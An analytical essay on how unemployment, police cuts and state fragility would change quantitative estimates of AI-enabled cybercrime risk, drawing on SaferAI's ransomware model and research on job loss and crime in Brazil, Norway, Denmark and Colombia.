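# How economic desperation and state fragility change the threat model for AI misuse

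## What an AI misuse assessment measures and what it takes for granted

An AI misuse assessment estimates how much harm people might deliberately cause with an AI system. It is based on a threat model, which describes who might attack, why, with what means, against what target and past which defences. AI developers use these assessments when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Most of the effort goes into measuring the model. Assessors usually assume, without saying so, that social conditions such as jobs, policing and public budgets will stay much the same over the next year.

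Suppose a developer releases the same model in two countries, one with a stable economy and one going through mass layoffs and police cuts. Which terms of the risk estimate should differ between the two countries?

### Four numbers multiplied together

The standard calculation has four terms:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

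A team led by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, applied this calculation to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) works through a ransomware example in full, showing what goes into each term. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this example the attackers also copy the files and threaten to publish them.

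An actor in this assessment is a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. It rents its ransomware from a larger criminal service and pays that service about a fifth of the ransoms it collects. It targets firms with 75 to 250 employees and breaks in through known, unpatched flaws in their web-facing software. To estimate the number of these gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware, then narrow the pool by gang size, preferred victim, type of extortion and method of entry. About 10 gangs remain, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

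Each gang makes an estimated 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. Staff time alone would allow about 150. Working backwards gives 350 from known successes and 400 from the steady payouts a gang needs to stay together. The estimate of 200 is a judgement that gives more weight to the staffing figure.

An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds. The attackers must get in (60%), run their code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), spread to other machines (65%) and complete five more steps, each with an 80% to 90% chance of success. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole attempt a 6.4% chance of success.

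Each successful attack does about $0.8 million in damage. Most of that is the $650,000 that recovery costs a typical victim, including lost business. The rest is the expected ransom of $165,000, since about 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000.

Ten gangs make 2,000 attempts, 128 of them succeed, and the expected harm from this one type of attack is roughly $102 million a year.

### Baseline risk, uplift and marginal risk

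That $102 million is the baseline risk, the expected harm when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is how much AI increases what attackers can do or how often they can do it. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the AI system minus the expected harm without it. Release decisions should depend on marginal risk, because a developer isn't responsible for ransomware attacks that would have happened anyway.

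Uplift is often expressed as a ratio, while marginal risk is an amount, so the same uplift can add different amounts of harm. A hypothetical model that doubles the number of attempts each gang can make, and changes nothing else, raises expected harm from $102 million to about $205 million, so the marginal risk is $102 million. If hardship had already doubled the number of gangs from 10 to 20 before the release, the uplift ratio would be the same, but expected harm would rise from $205 million to $410 million. The marginal risk would then be $205 million, twice as much as before, because twice as many gangs could use the model.

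A social condition that multiplies the baseline risk also multiplies the risk the AI system adds, unless it also weakens the system's uplift. An assessor therefore cannot treat social conditions as affecting only the baseline.

Murray and colleagues separate three forms of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks, which is the number of actors times the attempts each makes. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, and they offer no simple formula for it. They also point out that when nobody currently attempts a type of attack, the baseline is zero, so a ratio can't be used to predict how many people will start.

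### How SaferAI fills in the terms

A companion paper sets out the procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, by combining types of attacker, target and attack and discarding the implausible combinations. The cyber study kept nine, from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state intelligence unit that steals missile designs.
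2. Split each scenario into the four terms, and split the attack itself into steps.
3. Estimate the baseline from past incidents, court cases and security firms' data, with an expert review.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability. The cyber study used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
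5. Ask experts what each term would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into an overall range for the risk.

The assessment depends most on the fifth step, because no data directly link a benchmark score to a number of ransomware gangs. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each question they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. A single scenario required 50 such estimates from each person in each round, so the human panel covered only the small-firm ransomware model. For the other eight, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the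 results for implausible values.

The sixth step uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each term from that expert's stated range, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of draws, the results form a distribution, which can be very wide. For small-firm ransomware with the AI systems of October 2025, the middle 90% of the simulated experts' distribution runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

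In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with those AI systems than without them, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It fell for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. More than a year of AI progress has passed since then, so the study's other setting, in which AI can solve every problem in both benchmarks, is probably the better guide to current systems. The estimated risks were higher still in that setting.

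The term that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. It was the number of actors in some and the chance of success or the damage in others, but never the number of attempts per actor. This finding is useful to anyone asking about unemployment or policing, because if nearly all the uplift had come from better malware, an assessor could have studied the software and ignored the attackers' circumstances.

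Human and simulated experts agreed closely on probabilities, within 6% on average. On quantities (the number of actors, the attempts, the damage), the simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by as much as 70%, and the human experts also disagreed far more with one another. Layoffs and police cuts would first affect the number of actors and attempts, so reassessing the risk for hard times means adjusting the quantities that experts already find hardest to estimate.

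Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They offer the numbers for relative comparisons, such as which attacks to worry about first, and as specific claims that other experts can dispute. Likewise, any reassessment that starts from their figures may be able to defend the direction and rough size of a change, but not the dollar total.

### Why a capability threshold cannot register a recession

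Developers' own safety frameworks mostly do not include the multiplication step. According to Murray and colleagues' method paper, the frameworks of late 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set thresholds on what a model can do. A threshold might be the ability to break into a defended network without human help. The company tests the model and, if it crosses a threshold, applies the safeguards assigned to that level.

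Testing for capability is practical because a company can do it in its own laboratory before release, without forecasting unemployment. But capability is only the source of the risk. The model in the opening question would get the same score, cross the same thresholds and receive the same safeguards in both countries, however many people in the second country had lost their jobs.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024) argue in *The PPOu Framework* that the likelihood of misuse depends on attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. They divide assessment into three stages: whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does the task, and whether people use it that way. Testers can do most of the first two stages without knowing anything about the local economy. A change in attackers' circumstances would show up mainly in the third stage, after release, and only partly,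 because people who misuse AI try to hide it.

SaferAI's calculation holds social conditions fixed, though there are places where they could enter. The baseline figures come mostly from the preceding two or three years, so they reflect employment, policing and public spending in those years. The ransomware example uses lawful pay twice, once to estimate the cost of a ten-person team and once to check whether the totals are plausible. Each gang member ends up with perhaps $150,000 a year, against an assumed salary of $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia, and Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the totals are reasonable. But the model does not increase the number of gangs if the $30,000 job disappears. The simulated experts also cited the risk of detection by law enforcement as one reason why AI would not raise attempts by much. Their reasoning would imply more attempts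 if that risk fell, but the model has no setting for it.

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues also state that they do not claim the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption that AI might cause. Treating unemployment as a background condition for a ransomware attack is a different and more modest use, since the scenario still has an attacker, a sequence of steps and a measurable loss. But nobody has validated the method for that use either.

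### Three kinds of stress and the terms they could move

Economic desperation is a sudden or lasting loss of lawful income that leaves people unable to meet ordinary needs or obligations. It affects the calculation most directly through the number of actors. Someone who turns to crime gives up or risks lawful income, which economists call the opportunity cost of crime, and a person with no job has less of that income to lose.

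Fiscal stress is a government's inability to pay for its existing services from revenue and borrowing. It can occur without widespread desperation, for example when a government cuts police budgets to service its debt. It would most clearly affect attempts at misuse, because a gang that the police do not interrupt can keep working.

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, police, deliver services and enforce its decisions. State fragility means that this capacity is low or falling, in the extreme case so far that the government loses control of territory. Gangs may be able to operate from a fragile state where other countries' police cannot reach them, and a hospital or water utility attacked there may have nobody to restore its systems.

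| Condition | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Damage per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic desperation | More people with little to lose | More time and a more urgent need for money | Depends on the newcomers' skills | Poorer victims pay smaller ransoms but may not survive an outage |
| Fiscal stress | A lower risk of arrest may draw people in | Fewer arrests and shutdowns | Public bodies delay security work | Slower official help with recovery |
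| State fragility | Safe places to set up | Long periods without interruption | Weak defences at local targets | Essential services may stay down |

These are candidates for testing, and some may prove weak. Each change is expressed as a multiplier, the factor by which a term changes under stress. A multiplier of 1 means no change, and it can fall below 1, as when laid-off amateurs lower the average chance of success.

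Stress may change the probability term through a single step of the attack. Murray and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that attackers can run their code, partly because smaller firms have few security staff to respond to alerts. If layoffs at those firms raised only that figure, to 60%, the whole attack's chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 7.7%, a multiplier of 1.2.

The effect of layoffs and police cuts depends on where they happen. They would mostly change the number of actors and attempts if they happened where attackers live, and the chance of success and the damage if they happened where victims live. These can be different countries. The members of the gang in the example would otherwise be earning wages in Russia, but their victims may be anywhere. Much of the added risk from a deep recession might therefore fall on other countries, including prosperous ones where unemployment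 has not changed.

The terms also affect one another. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, shortens the calculation to threat times vulnerability times consequence. It warns that this is a rule of thumb, because attackers adapt to defences and the consequences of one attack change what people attempt next. Murray and colleagues note that a better chance of success should attract more attackers, but that SaferAI's models leave out this link.

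A recession makes this harder to ignore because it can change several terms at once, in opposite directions. It might double the number of gangs but fill the new ones with beginners, who fail more often. An assessor who counted only the first effect would overstate the risk. The method paper describes how to handle a cause that several steps share, such as an attacker's skill, by adding it to the model as its own variable and estimating each step given its value. Economic stress could be added in the same way, with experts estimating all four terms for a stable year and for a bad one.

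## Describing the economic and political stress to be assessed

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has warned of "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country", as Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Anyone using that warning in a risk calculation would have to specify the level of unemployment, who is unemployed, and for how long. "A crisis" is also too vague, since it covers both a one-year recession in Denmark and the collapse of a government.

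An assessor has to start with who loses income, because a laid-off network engineer and a laid-off shop assistant would bring different skills to a criminal gang. *Workforce in motion*, a ten-year forecast for the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), estimates that more than 70% of declining US employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport, although people often picture AI replacing well-paid professionals.

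In the same forecast, about 11 million US workers may need to move to a new occupation within the decade. Speed matters because this would be 1.1 million workers a year if spread evenly, but nearly 4 million a year if it all happened in three years. The length of time out of work matters too, because savings may last through a two-month gap between jobs but run out during a two-year one. People with no savings or credit to cover spending until their income returns face what economists call a liquidity constraint. Unemployment benefits can delay this constraint, so desperation may peak when benefits expire, months after the layoffs.

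The assessor must also say which country is under stress and whether its police and public services are shrinking at the same time. For a cross-border attack, the assessor must describe both the attackers' country and the victims'.

### Four scenarios

Scenario A is a recession in a capable state. Output falls and unemployment rises quickly in most industries, then both recover within two or three years. The government borrows to pay benefits and keeps its police and courts running. The US recession of 2020 is a close match. Unemployment jumped to nearly 15% in April and was back at about 4% by the end of 2021, while the federal government borrowed heavily to extend benefits. The recession of 2008–09 does not fit because unemployment took until about 2015 to return to its earlier level.

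In scenario B, employers permanently need fewer office workers, but public services stay intact. The economy grows and most other people keep their jobs. Unemployment benefits, which governments design for short gaps between jobs, run out before many displaced workers find jobs with similar pay.

Scenario C has the same job losses as B, but tax revenue falls and the government then cuts police and other services. Any difference in estimated risk between B and C therefore comes from the lost revenue and the service cuts.

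In Scenario D, AI is deployed in an already fragile state. The government could not tax, police or provide services across its whole territory even before AI arrived. Many people there have informal work and no unemployment insurance, so the scenario doesn't need a new wave of layoffs.

| Scenario | Loss of income | Income support | Police and services | Observable indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
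| A. Recession, capable state | Fast and broad; over in two to three years | Covers much of the gap | Intact | Unemployment up 3 points or more within 18 months; falling GDP; steady police numbers |
| B. Lasting white-collar displacement | Mostly office work; five years or more | Runs out too early | Intact | White-collar jobs below trend while GDP grows; more long-term unemployment; fewer entry-level vacancies; steady police numbers |
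| C. Displacement with fiscal stress | Same as B | Shrinks with revenue | Shrinking | The signs of B, plus two years of falling tax receipts after inflation; police numbers down 10% or more; longer court backlogs |
| D. Already fragile state | Low and insecure incomes throughout | Little or none | Missing or unpaid in some areas | Tax revenue below about 15% of GDP; unpaid police or soldiers; armed groups holding territory |

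The cut-offs are judgements. Nobody has shown that a 10% police cut changes attackers' behaviour and a 9% cut does not. They are meant to ensure that two experts estimating the risk in C picture roughly the same country.

### What fragility indices capture and miss

Two measures can help identify scenario D. The Fund for Peace, a US non-profit, publishes the Fragile States Index every year. The index scores nearly 180 countries from 0 to 10 on each of twelve indicators, including the security apparatus, public services, economic decline and divisions among elites, and adds up the scores. A higher total means a more fragile state. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity to cope with it. Its *States of Fragility* reports, which appear every two or three years, cover six dimensions: economic, environmental, human,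 political, security and societal.

Both measures are good at separating chronically weak states from strong ones but much worse at predicting sudden change. The 2010 edition of the Fund for Peace's index placed Tunisia and Libya in the less fragile half of its ranking, and both governments fell in 2011. A national score can also hide local problems, such as a city losing half its police officers, and two countries with the same total may have quite different problems. For a misuse assessment, the separate scores for security and public services are more useful than the total.

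These indices of state weakness also miss safe havens for cybercrime that a capable government tolerates. The ransomware gang in SaferAI's example operates from Russia, whose government has plenty of police but often tolerates gangs that attack foreigners. The indices also don't measure how quickly a hospital could restore its computers after an attack. And they would rate a rich country in scenario B as stable, so an assessor needs employment and budget data to distinguish scenarios A, B and C.

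### Where the United States stood in late 2026

The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

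This looks more like B than A. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, according to an early estimate in a Taiwanese news summary (方, 2026, *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*). The unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat better than it is, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, and the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. One economist quoted by Rainey saw the November figures as a sign of an economy at or near full employment, while another saw an economy stuck with little hiring and little firing.

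The stress so far is a mild case of B. The shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5% of the expected white-collar jobs. Anthropic has outlined three levels of AI disruption to the US job market, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reported that a fifth of white-collar jobs could go within four years. A fifth of today's total would be 6.4 million, more than four times the current shortfall.

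The researchers also found that the missing jobs mostly come from employers not hiring people, rather than laying them off. A graduate who cannot get a first office job may be working in a shop, studying or living with parents. That graduate may be frustrated or poor, but most research on job loss and crime follows displaced workers, who had jobs and lost them.

Workers' share of national income is also falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Another official measure is also at a record low, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had stayed between 60% and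 65% from the Second World War until early this century, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) notes, so most of the decline can't have been caused by generative AI, which arrived two decades later. Workers can still earn more from a smaller share when the economy grows, but hourly wages rose by only 3% over the past year, while inflation was 3.7%.

### How much of this AI has caused

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company doing badly overall would not produce the result. The losses were concentrated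 where AI replaces tasks and were not limited to technology companies. This does not prove that AI caused the losses, since something else could have affected junior staff in those occupations in particular.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reached a different conclusion. They compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In heavily exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, and by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, but they found no detectable effect on employment. Averages over all ages could hide losses among the youngest workers, which would explain part of the disagreement, but not why Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw the adjustment mainly in jobs and Edlich and Slok saw it in pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, the people under pressure still have jobs,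 and an assessor who tracks only unemployment will miss them.

Employers' explanations are less reliable, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, according to 方. They attributed only 1,265 to AI in October, which is hard to reconcile with steadily growing displacement.

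The 1.5 million shortfall has possible causes other than AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also links the recent weakness to interest rates and inflation. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but urged the country to prepare for serious disruption. So AI has probably kept some young people out of exposed occupations, but how much of the shortfall it explains is unknown.

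### Whether job losses would reduce public revenue

The difference between B and C is money. Ortiz (2026) argues in *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* that job losses from AI will reduce the taxes that pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. Governments raise a large part of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social contributions, and each laid-off worker may also claim benefits. The opposing argument is that AI makes the economy larger and governments can tax the extra profits and spending.

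The disagreement depends on how far the wage share falls, how much AI enlarges the economy, and how much more heavily the government taxes wages than profits. Suppose national income is $1,000 billion, half of it wages, and the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits. It collects $225 billion. If the wage share falls to 45% and nothing else changes, revenue drops to $217.5 billion, and AI would have to make the economy about 3.4% larger to restore it. If the wage share falls to 30%, revenue drops to $195 billion, and the economy would have to be about 15% larger. If the government taxed wages and profits at the same rate, the shift would not change its revenue.

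For now, the US evidence supports the optimists. International Business Times reports that domestic corporate profits before tax were up 23.4% in the third quarter. Edlich and Slok estimate that at least $28 billion a year in labour income is lost to AI. Taxed at 30%, that would have yielded $8.4 billion, a tiny amount in an economy of about $33 trillion. Some policy proposals already depend on the gains. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven growth to create jobs in care, education and public services.

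But the government that collects the extra tax may not be the one that pays the police. US cities and counties fund most policing, largely from property taxes, sales taxes and state grants, and they cannot run deficits as the federal government can. A city full of empty offices could find itself in scenario C while federal revenue rises. The same mismatch can occur between countries. If an AI system replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippines loses their income tax and a company in California may book the profit. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, warns that automation could hit developing countries especially hard because so many rely on demand for their labour. Ortiz, however, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, against 26% in low-income countries.

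### One cause behind the stress and the uplift

An AI system that can do a junior programmer's work can also help an amateur write malware, and one that can handle customer calls can also run a telephone scam. Some of the capabilities that put people out of work therefore also help attackers. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in August Gates listed both job loss and malicious use among AI's main risks.

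Bales describes a broader version of this, a "polycrisis" in which several harms from AI interact and do more damage than they would separately. Unemployment and inequality might cause unrest that weakens the state, leaving it less able to stop cyberattacks. The attacks would then use up more of the state's capacity, much as Covid left British hospitals with little capacity for other care. Bales presents this as plausible enough to investigate, not as a forecast, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. AI might instead strengthen cyber defence or make governments more capable. The paper gives good reason to include the interaction in an assessment, but no basis for estimating the size of its effect.

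Even a simple correlation changes the answer. Take SaferAI's ransomware baseline of $102 million a year and imagine two equally likely futures:

- AI advances slowly. Unemployment stays normal and AI raises expected harm by half, which adds $51 million.
- AI advances quickly. Economic stress doubles the baseline to $204 million and AI then triples it, which adds $408 million.

The average marginal risk is about $230 million. An assessor who averaged the stress multiplier (1.5) and the uplift ratio (2.25) separately and then combined them would get only $191 million. A simulation that drew the two numbers independently would produce the same low average and too few of the worst outcomes, in which both numbers are high.

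The correlation should be strongest in B and C, where AI causes the job losses. In A, a banking collapse could raise unemployment without any advance in AI, and might slow deployment by cutting investment. In D, the fragility existed before the AI did. Timing also weakens the correlation, because attackers can use a model on the day it is released, while layoffs may take years and police cuts come later still. An assessor should therefore assess a model against the conditions expected for as long as people will use it.

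A common cause also complicates the definition of marginal risk. One developer's release barely changes national unemployment, so that developer can treat the stress as given and count $408 million as its marginal risk in the fast future. A government weighing AI deployment as a whole cannot treat the stress as given, because the extra unemployment would not have occurred without AI. The right comparison for the government is between $612 million and the original $102 million, a difference of $510 million.

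## Estimating how many more people turn to crime after losing work

Most people who lose a job never commit a crime. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) found that about 1 in 700 male workers were prosecuted for a profit-motivated crime in the year before a mass layoff, and about 1 in 500 in an average year after it. That is a large proportional increase in a very small number. To turn it into a multiplier for the number of actors, an assessor needs to know why the increase happens, how many people it applies to and whether it would extend to online crime.

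### Becker's model and its rivals

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people commit crimes when crime pays better than the lawful alternative. In its simplest form, a person turns to crime if:

criminal gain − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment) > lawful income given up

Suppose a worker earns $3,000 a month and could make $4,000 a month from fraud. Each month of fraud carries a 4% chance of an arrest that would cost the worker $50,000 in lost freedom and future pay. The expected punishment is $2,000 a month, which leaves $2,000 from fraud, so the worker keeps the job. If the employer then closes and the best lawful option is casual work at $1,000 a month, fraud is worth $1,000 a month more than lawful work, even though it is no more profitable or safer than before.

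Almost everyone who loses work stays honest, so a realistic version of the model also counts guilt, shame and the difficulty of learning to commit crime. The number of new offenders depends on how many people were already close to offending. That number can't be calculated from the model, but the model suggests that AI could raise it. A tool that makes fraud more profitable brings more people close to committing it, and layoffs then lead more of them to do so.

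Researchers have proposed other reasons why job loss might lead to crime, and each would leave a different pattern in the data. If people steal because they have no savings or credit to cover the rent, crime should fall while they receive benefits and rise sharply when the benefits stop. If the cause is free time, crime should rise most on working days, and money alone should not reduce it much. If the stress of losing a job weakens self-control, people should also commit more crimes that earn them nothing, such as assaults and traffic offences.

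### What happened after mass layoffs

Comparing the crime rates of employed and unemployed people would be misleading, because an employer may fire someone for the same behaviour that later leads to an arrest. Economists therefore study mass layoffs, in which a firm cuts about a third or more of its staff, usually because the firm is in trouble and not because of anything a particular worker did. They then compare the change in crime among workers who lost their jobs with the change among similar workers at other firms.

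Britto and his co-authors linked Brazilian employment records to criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. They matched each laid-off man aged 20 to 50 with a man at a firm that had no mass layoff who was the same age and had the same pay band, industry, state and time in the job. Over the four years after the laid-off men lost their jobs, their yearly probability of prosecution rose by 23%. It rose by 43% for economically motivated crimes, which include theft, robbery, drug trafficking, fraud and extortion, and by 17% for violent crimes.

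The effect in Norway was similar at first but faded. In *Job Displacement and Crime*, Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues followed 361,385 men aged 18 to 40 who had been in their jobs for at least two years. Criminal charges rose by about 20% in the year of the layoff, and property crime rose by about 60% from a low base.

The most detailed figures for Denmark come from *Job Displacement and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2016), an early version of the research. The men studied were older, born between 1945 and 1960, and had long been with their employers. After they lost their jobs, their yearly probability of committing any crime rose by 0.52 percentage points from 1.33%, an increase of 39%.

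*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) studied 457,096 male and female workers in Medellín, a city with a long history of gang violence. It counted only first arrests, so its figures describe people entering crime. First arrests rose by 47% in the year of a mass layoff and 35% the year after. These figures cover everyone at the affected firms, including people who kept their jobs, so the effect on those who lost theirs may have been larger.

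| Study | Workers | All recorded crime | Economic or property crime | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britto and colleagues, Brazil | Men aged 20–50 | +23% | +43% | Steady for four years |
| Rege and colleagues, Norway | Men aged 18–40 | +20% | About +60% | Declines after the first year |
| Bennett and Ouazad, Denmark | Men born 1945–60 | +39% | +0.38 percentage points | Still raised after four years |
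| Khanna and colleagues, Medellín | Men and women aged 20–60 | +47% (first arrests) | Sharper than for violent crime | Shrinks over five years |

Recorded crime rose by between a fifth and a half in all four places, even though these countries differ widely in wealth, welfare and violence. The amount of income lost poorly predicts how much crime rises. Norwegian workers lost only 10–15% of their earnings over the following years, compared with 40% in Brazil, but their property crime rose at least as much in percentage terms.

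In Brazil, the rise in crime after job loss came entirely from young men and those who had only recently started their jobs, and it did not vary with education or income. But the men in the sample averaged about ten years of schooling, so few of them resembled a laid-off software engineer, and the result is weak evidence that professionals would respond as strongly as labourers. In the early Danish study, the effect came from workers with at most a high school education. An assessor looking at white-collar layoffs should therefore treat the Brazilian percentage as closer to an upper bound than a central estimate.

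### What unemployment benefits change

In Brazil, workers who had claimed unemployment benefits after one layoff could claim again only if their next layoff came at least 16 months later. Someone laid off a few days after that cut-off could get up to five months of benefits, worth about 78% of earlier pay on average, while someone laid off a few days before it usually got nothing. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a difference in crime between them probably came from the money.

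In the first six months, prosecutions were 21% lower among workers who had barely qualified for benefits. Not all of them claimed, and Britto and colleagues estimate that the reduction was 37% among those who received benefits because of the rule, enough to cancel the usual effect of losing a job. The result is only marginally significant (p = 8.3%), though it was larger and more precise for workers under 30. The workers studied had also lost two jobs within about a year and a half, so they probably had less saved than long-serving office staff.

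The protection ended when benefits ran out. Arrests of people caught in the act then rose by 36%, and by 55% among younger workers. People know months ahead when their benefits will end, so the increase suggests that many could not save for the loss of income.

A shortage of cash fits the Brazilian pattern best. Free time can't explain it, since workers with benefits stayed unemployed for longer and still committed less crime. The opportunity cost of crime doesn't explain it well either, because Brazil does not cancel benefits when it arrests a recipient. Data from Medellín also support the cash explanation. Among workers there with no consumer credit before the layoff, first arrests rose by 63%. A banking reform then opened new branches in parts of the city, and easier access to credit weakened the link between job loss and arrest.

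In Denmark, by contrast, *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2020) found that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings on crime. It used changes in the benefit formula to separate the effect of benefits from that of lost wages. One likely reason for the different results is that the Brazilian test compared a substantial benefit with almost none, while the Danish one compared different amounts within a generous system. A slightly larger payment may change very little for someone whose existing benefit already covers the rent.

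In Denmark, the conditions attached to benefits seem to have mattered more. Crime was lower when benefits came with compulsory activities, such as training, than when they came without conditions. *The effect of active labour market policies on crime* (Fallesen, Geerdsen and colleagues, 2018) also found that a Danish programme for unemployed men without insurance reduced property crime, and that higher earnings could not explain the reduction. Keeping people busy, or in contact with someone who expected them to turn up, apparently helped.

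Norwegian data show that free time contributes to the increase in crime after job loss. Rege and colleagues knew the date of each offence and found that most kinds of crime, including fights and drug offences, rose more on working days than at weekends. Property crime did not, apparently because people who steal for money do so whenever they can. Offences that earn no money also increased, which suggests that stress plays a part too.

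Lack of cash is probably the most important way that job loss leads to AI misuse aimed at money, and the timing of benefits matters as much as the timing of layoffs. The Danish and Brazilian studies disagree on other points, but both found that crime jumped when eligibility for benefits ended. In scenario A, the recession in a capable state, benefits may hold the multiplier close to 1 for most of the slump. In scenario B, the increase would come late, when benefits run out. In scenario C, it would come sooner because the government also cuts benefits.

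### From displaced workers to all workers

A 43% increase among people who lost their jobs is not a 43% increase in crime. If 10% of workers lose their jobs and their economic offending rises by 43%, total economic offending by workers rises by about 4.3%:

0.10 × 0.43 = 0.043

At Brazil's rate of 0.14%, about 1,400 men in a male workforce of 1 million would be prosecuted for an economic crime in an ordinary year. If 100,000 of the men were laid off, the number prosecuted among them would rise from 140 to 200, bringing the total to 1,460.

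The 4.3% estimate holds only if people who lose their jobs were previously as likely to offend as everyone else. In Brazil, even before the layoffs, the matched workers who kept their jobs had a prosecution rate 25% lower than that of the workers who lost theirs. If the same gap holds for economic crime, the increase is about 5.5%.

Another correction lowers the estimate, because people without formal jobs already commit some of the crime and the layoffs do not affect them directly. If workers committed only half of all economic crime, a 4.3% rise in their offending would increase the total by only about 2.2%. Crime by workers' relatives raises the estimate slightly. Prosecutions rose by 18% among sons living with a laid-off Brazilian worker, and in Medellín the effect on relatives was about half as large as the effect on the workers.

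The 10% should also include people who lost their jobs in earlier years. The effect in Brazil lasted at least four years, although many of the men had found work by then. If 4% of workers lose their jobs each year for three years, the share to use is closer to 12% than to 4%, even if the unemployment rate has hardly changed.

The share of workers who lose their jobs should also be measured among the people attackers come from. If the whole US white-collar shortfall, about 4.5% of expected jobs, were layoffs, economic offending by white-collar workers would rise by an estimated 1.9% only. If a fifth of white-collar workers lost their jobs, it would rise by 8.6%. The share losing work could be much higher in a narrow speciality such as network security than in the workforce as a whole.

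Most of that shortfall is missed hiring, though, and the layoff percentages do not cover graduates who never got a first job. Missing out on a first job probably has some effect on crime too, since these graduates may have no savings and no claim to benefits. Khanna and colleagues also cite earlier research linking poor job prospects on leaving school to later crime.

### Why estimates for whole areas are larger

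Studies of states and counties suggest a much stronger response. *Identifying the Effect of Unemployment on Crime* (Raphael and Winter-Ebmer, 2001) used US state data on seven serious offences. To separate the effect of unemployment from other differences between states, it looked at changes in unemployment caused by defence contracts and oil shocks, which should have little to do with local crime. Rege and colleagues summarise this study and a later one as finding that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased property crime by 4–6%.

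The individual estimates imply a much smaller increase. If one more worker in a hundred loses a job and that person's economic offending rises by 43%, workers' total economic offending rises by 0.43%, about a tenth of the area-level figure.

Part of the gap arises because the unemployment rate counts people who are out of work at one time, and more people than that are unemployed at some point during a year. If each spell lasts six months, an extra point of unemployment means that about two extra workers in a hundred lose their jobs during the year. Adjusting for this would double 0.43% to 0.86%, which is still far below 4%.

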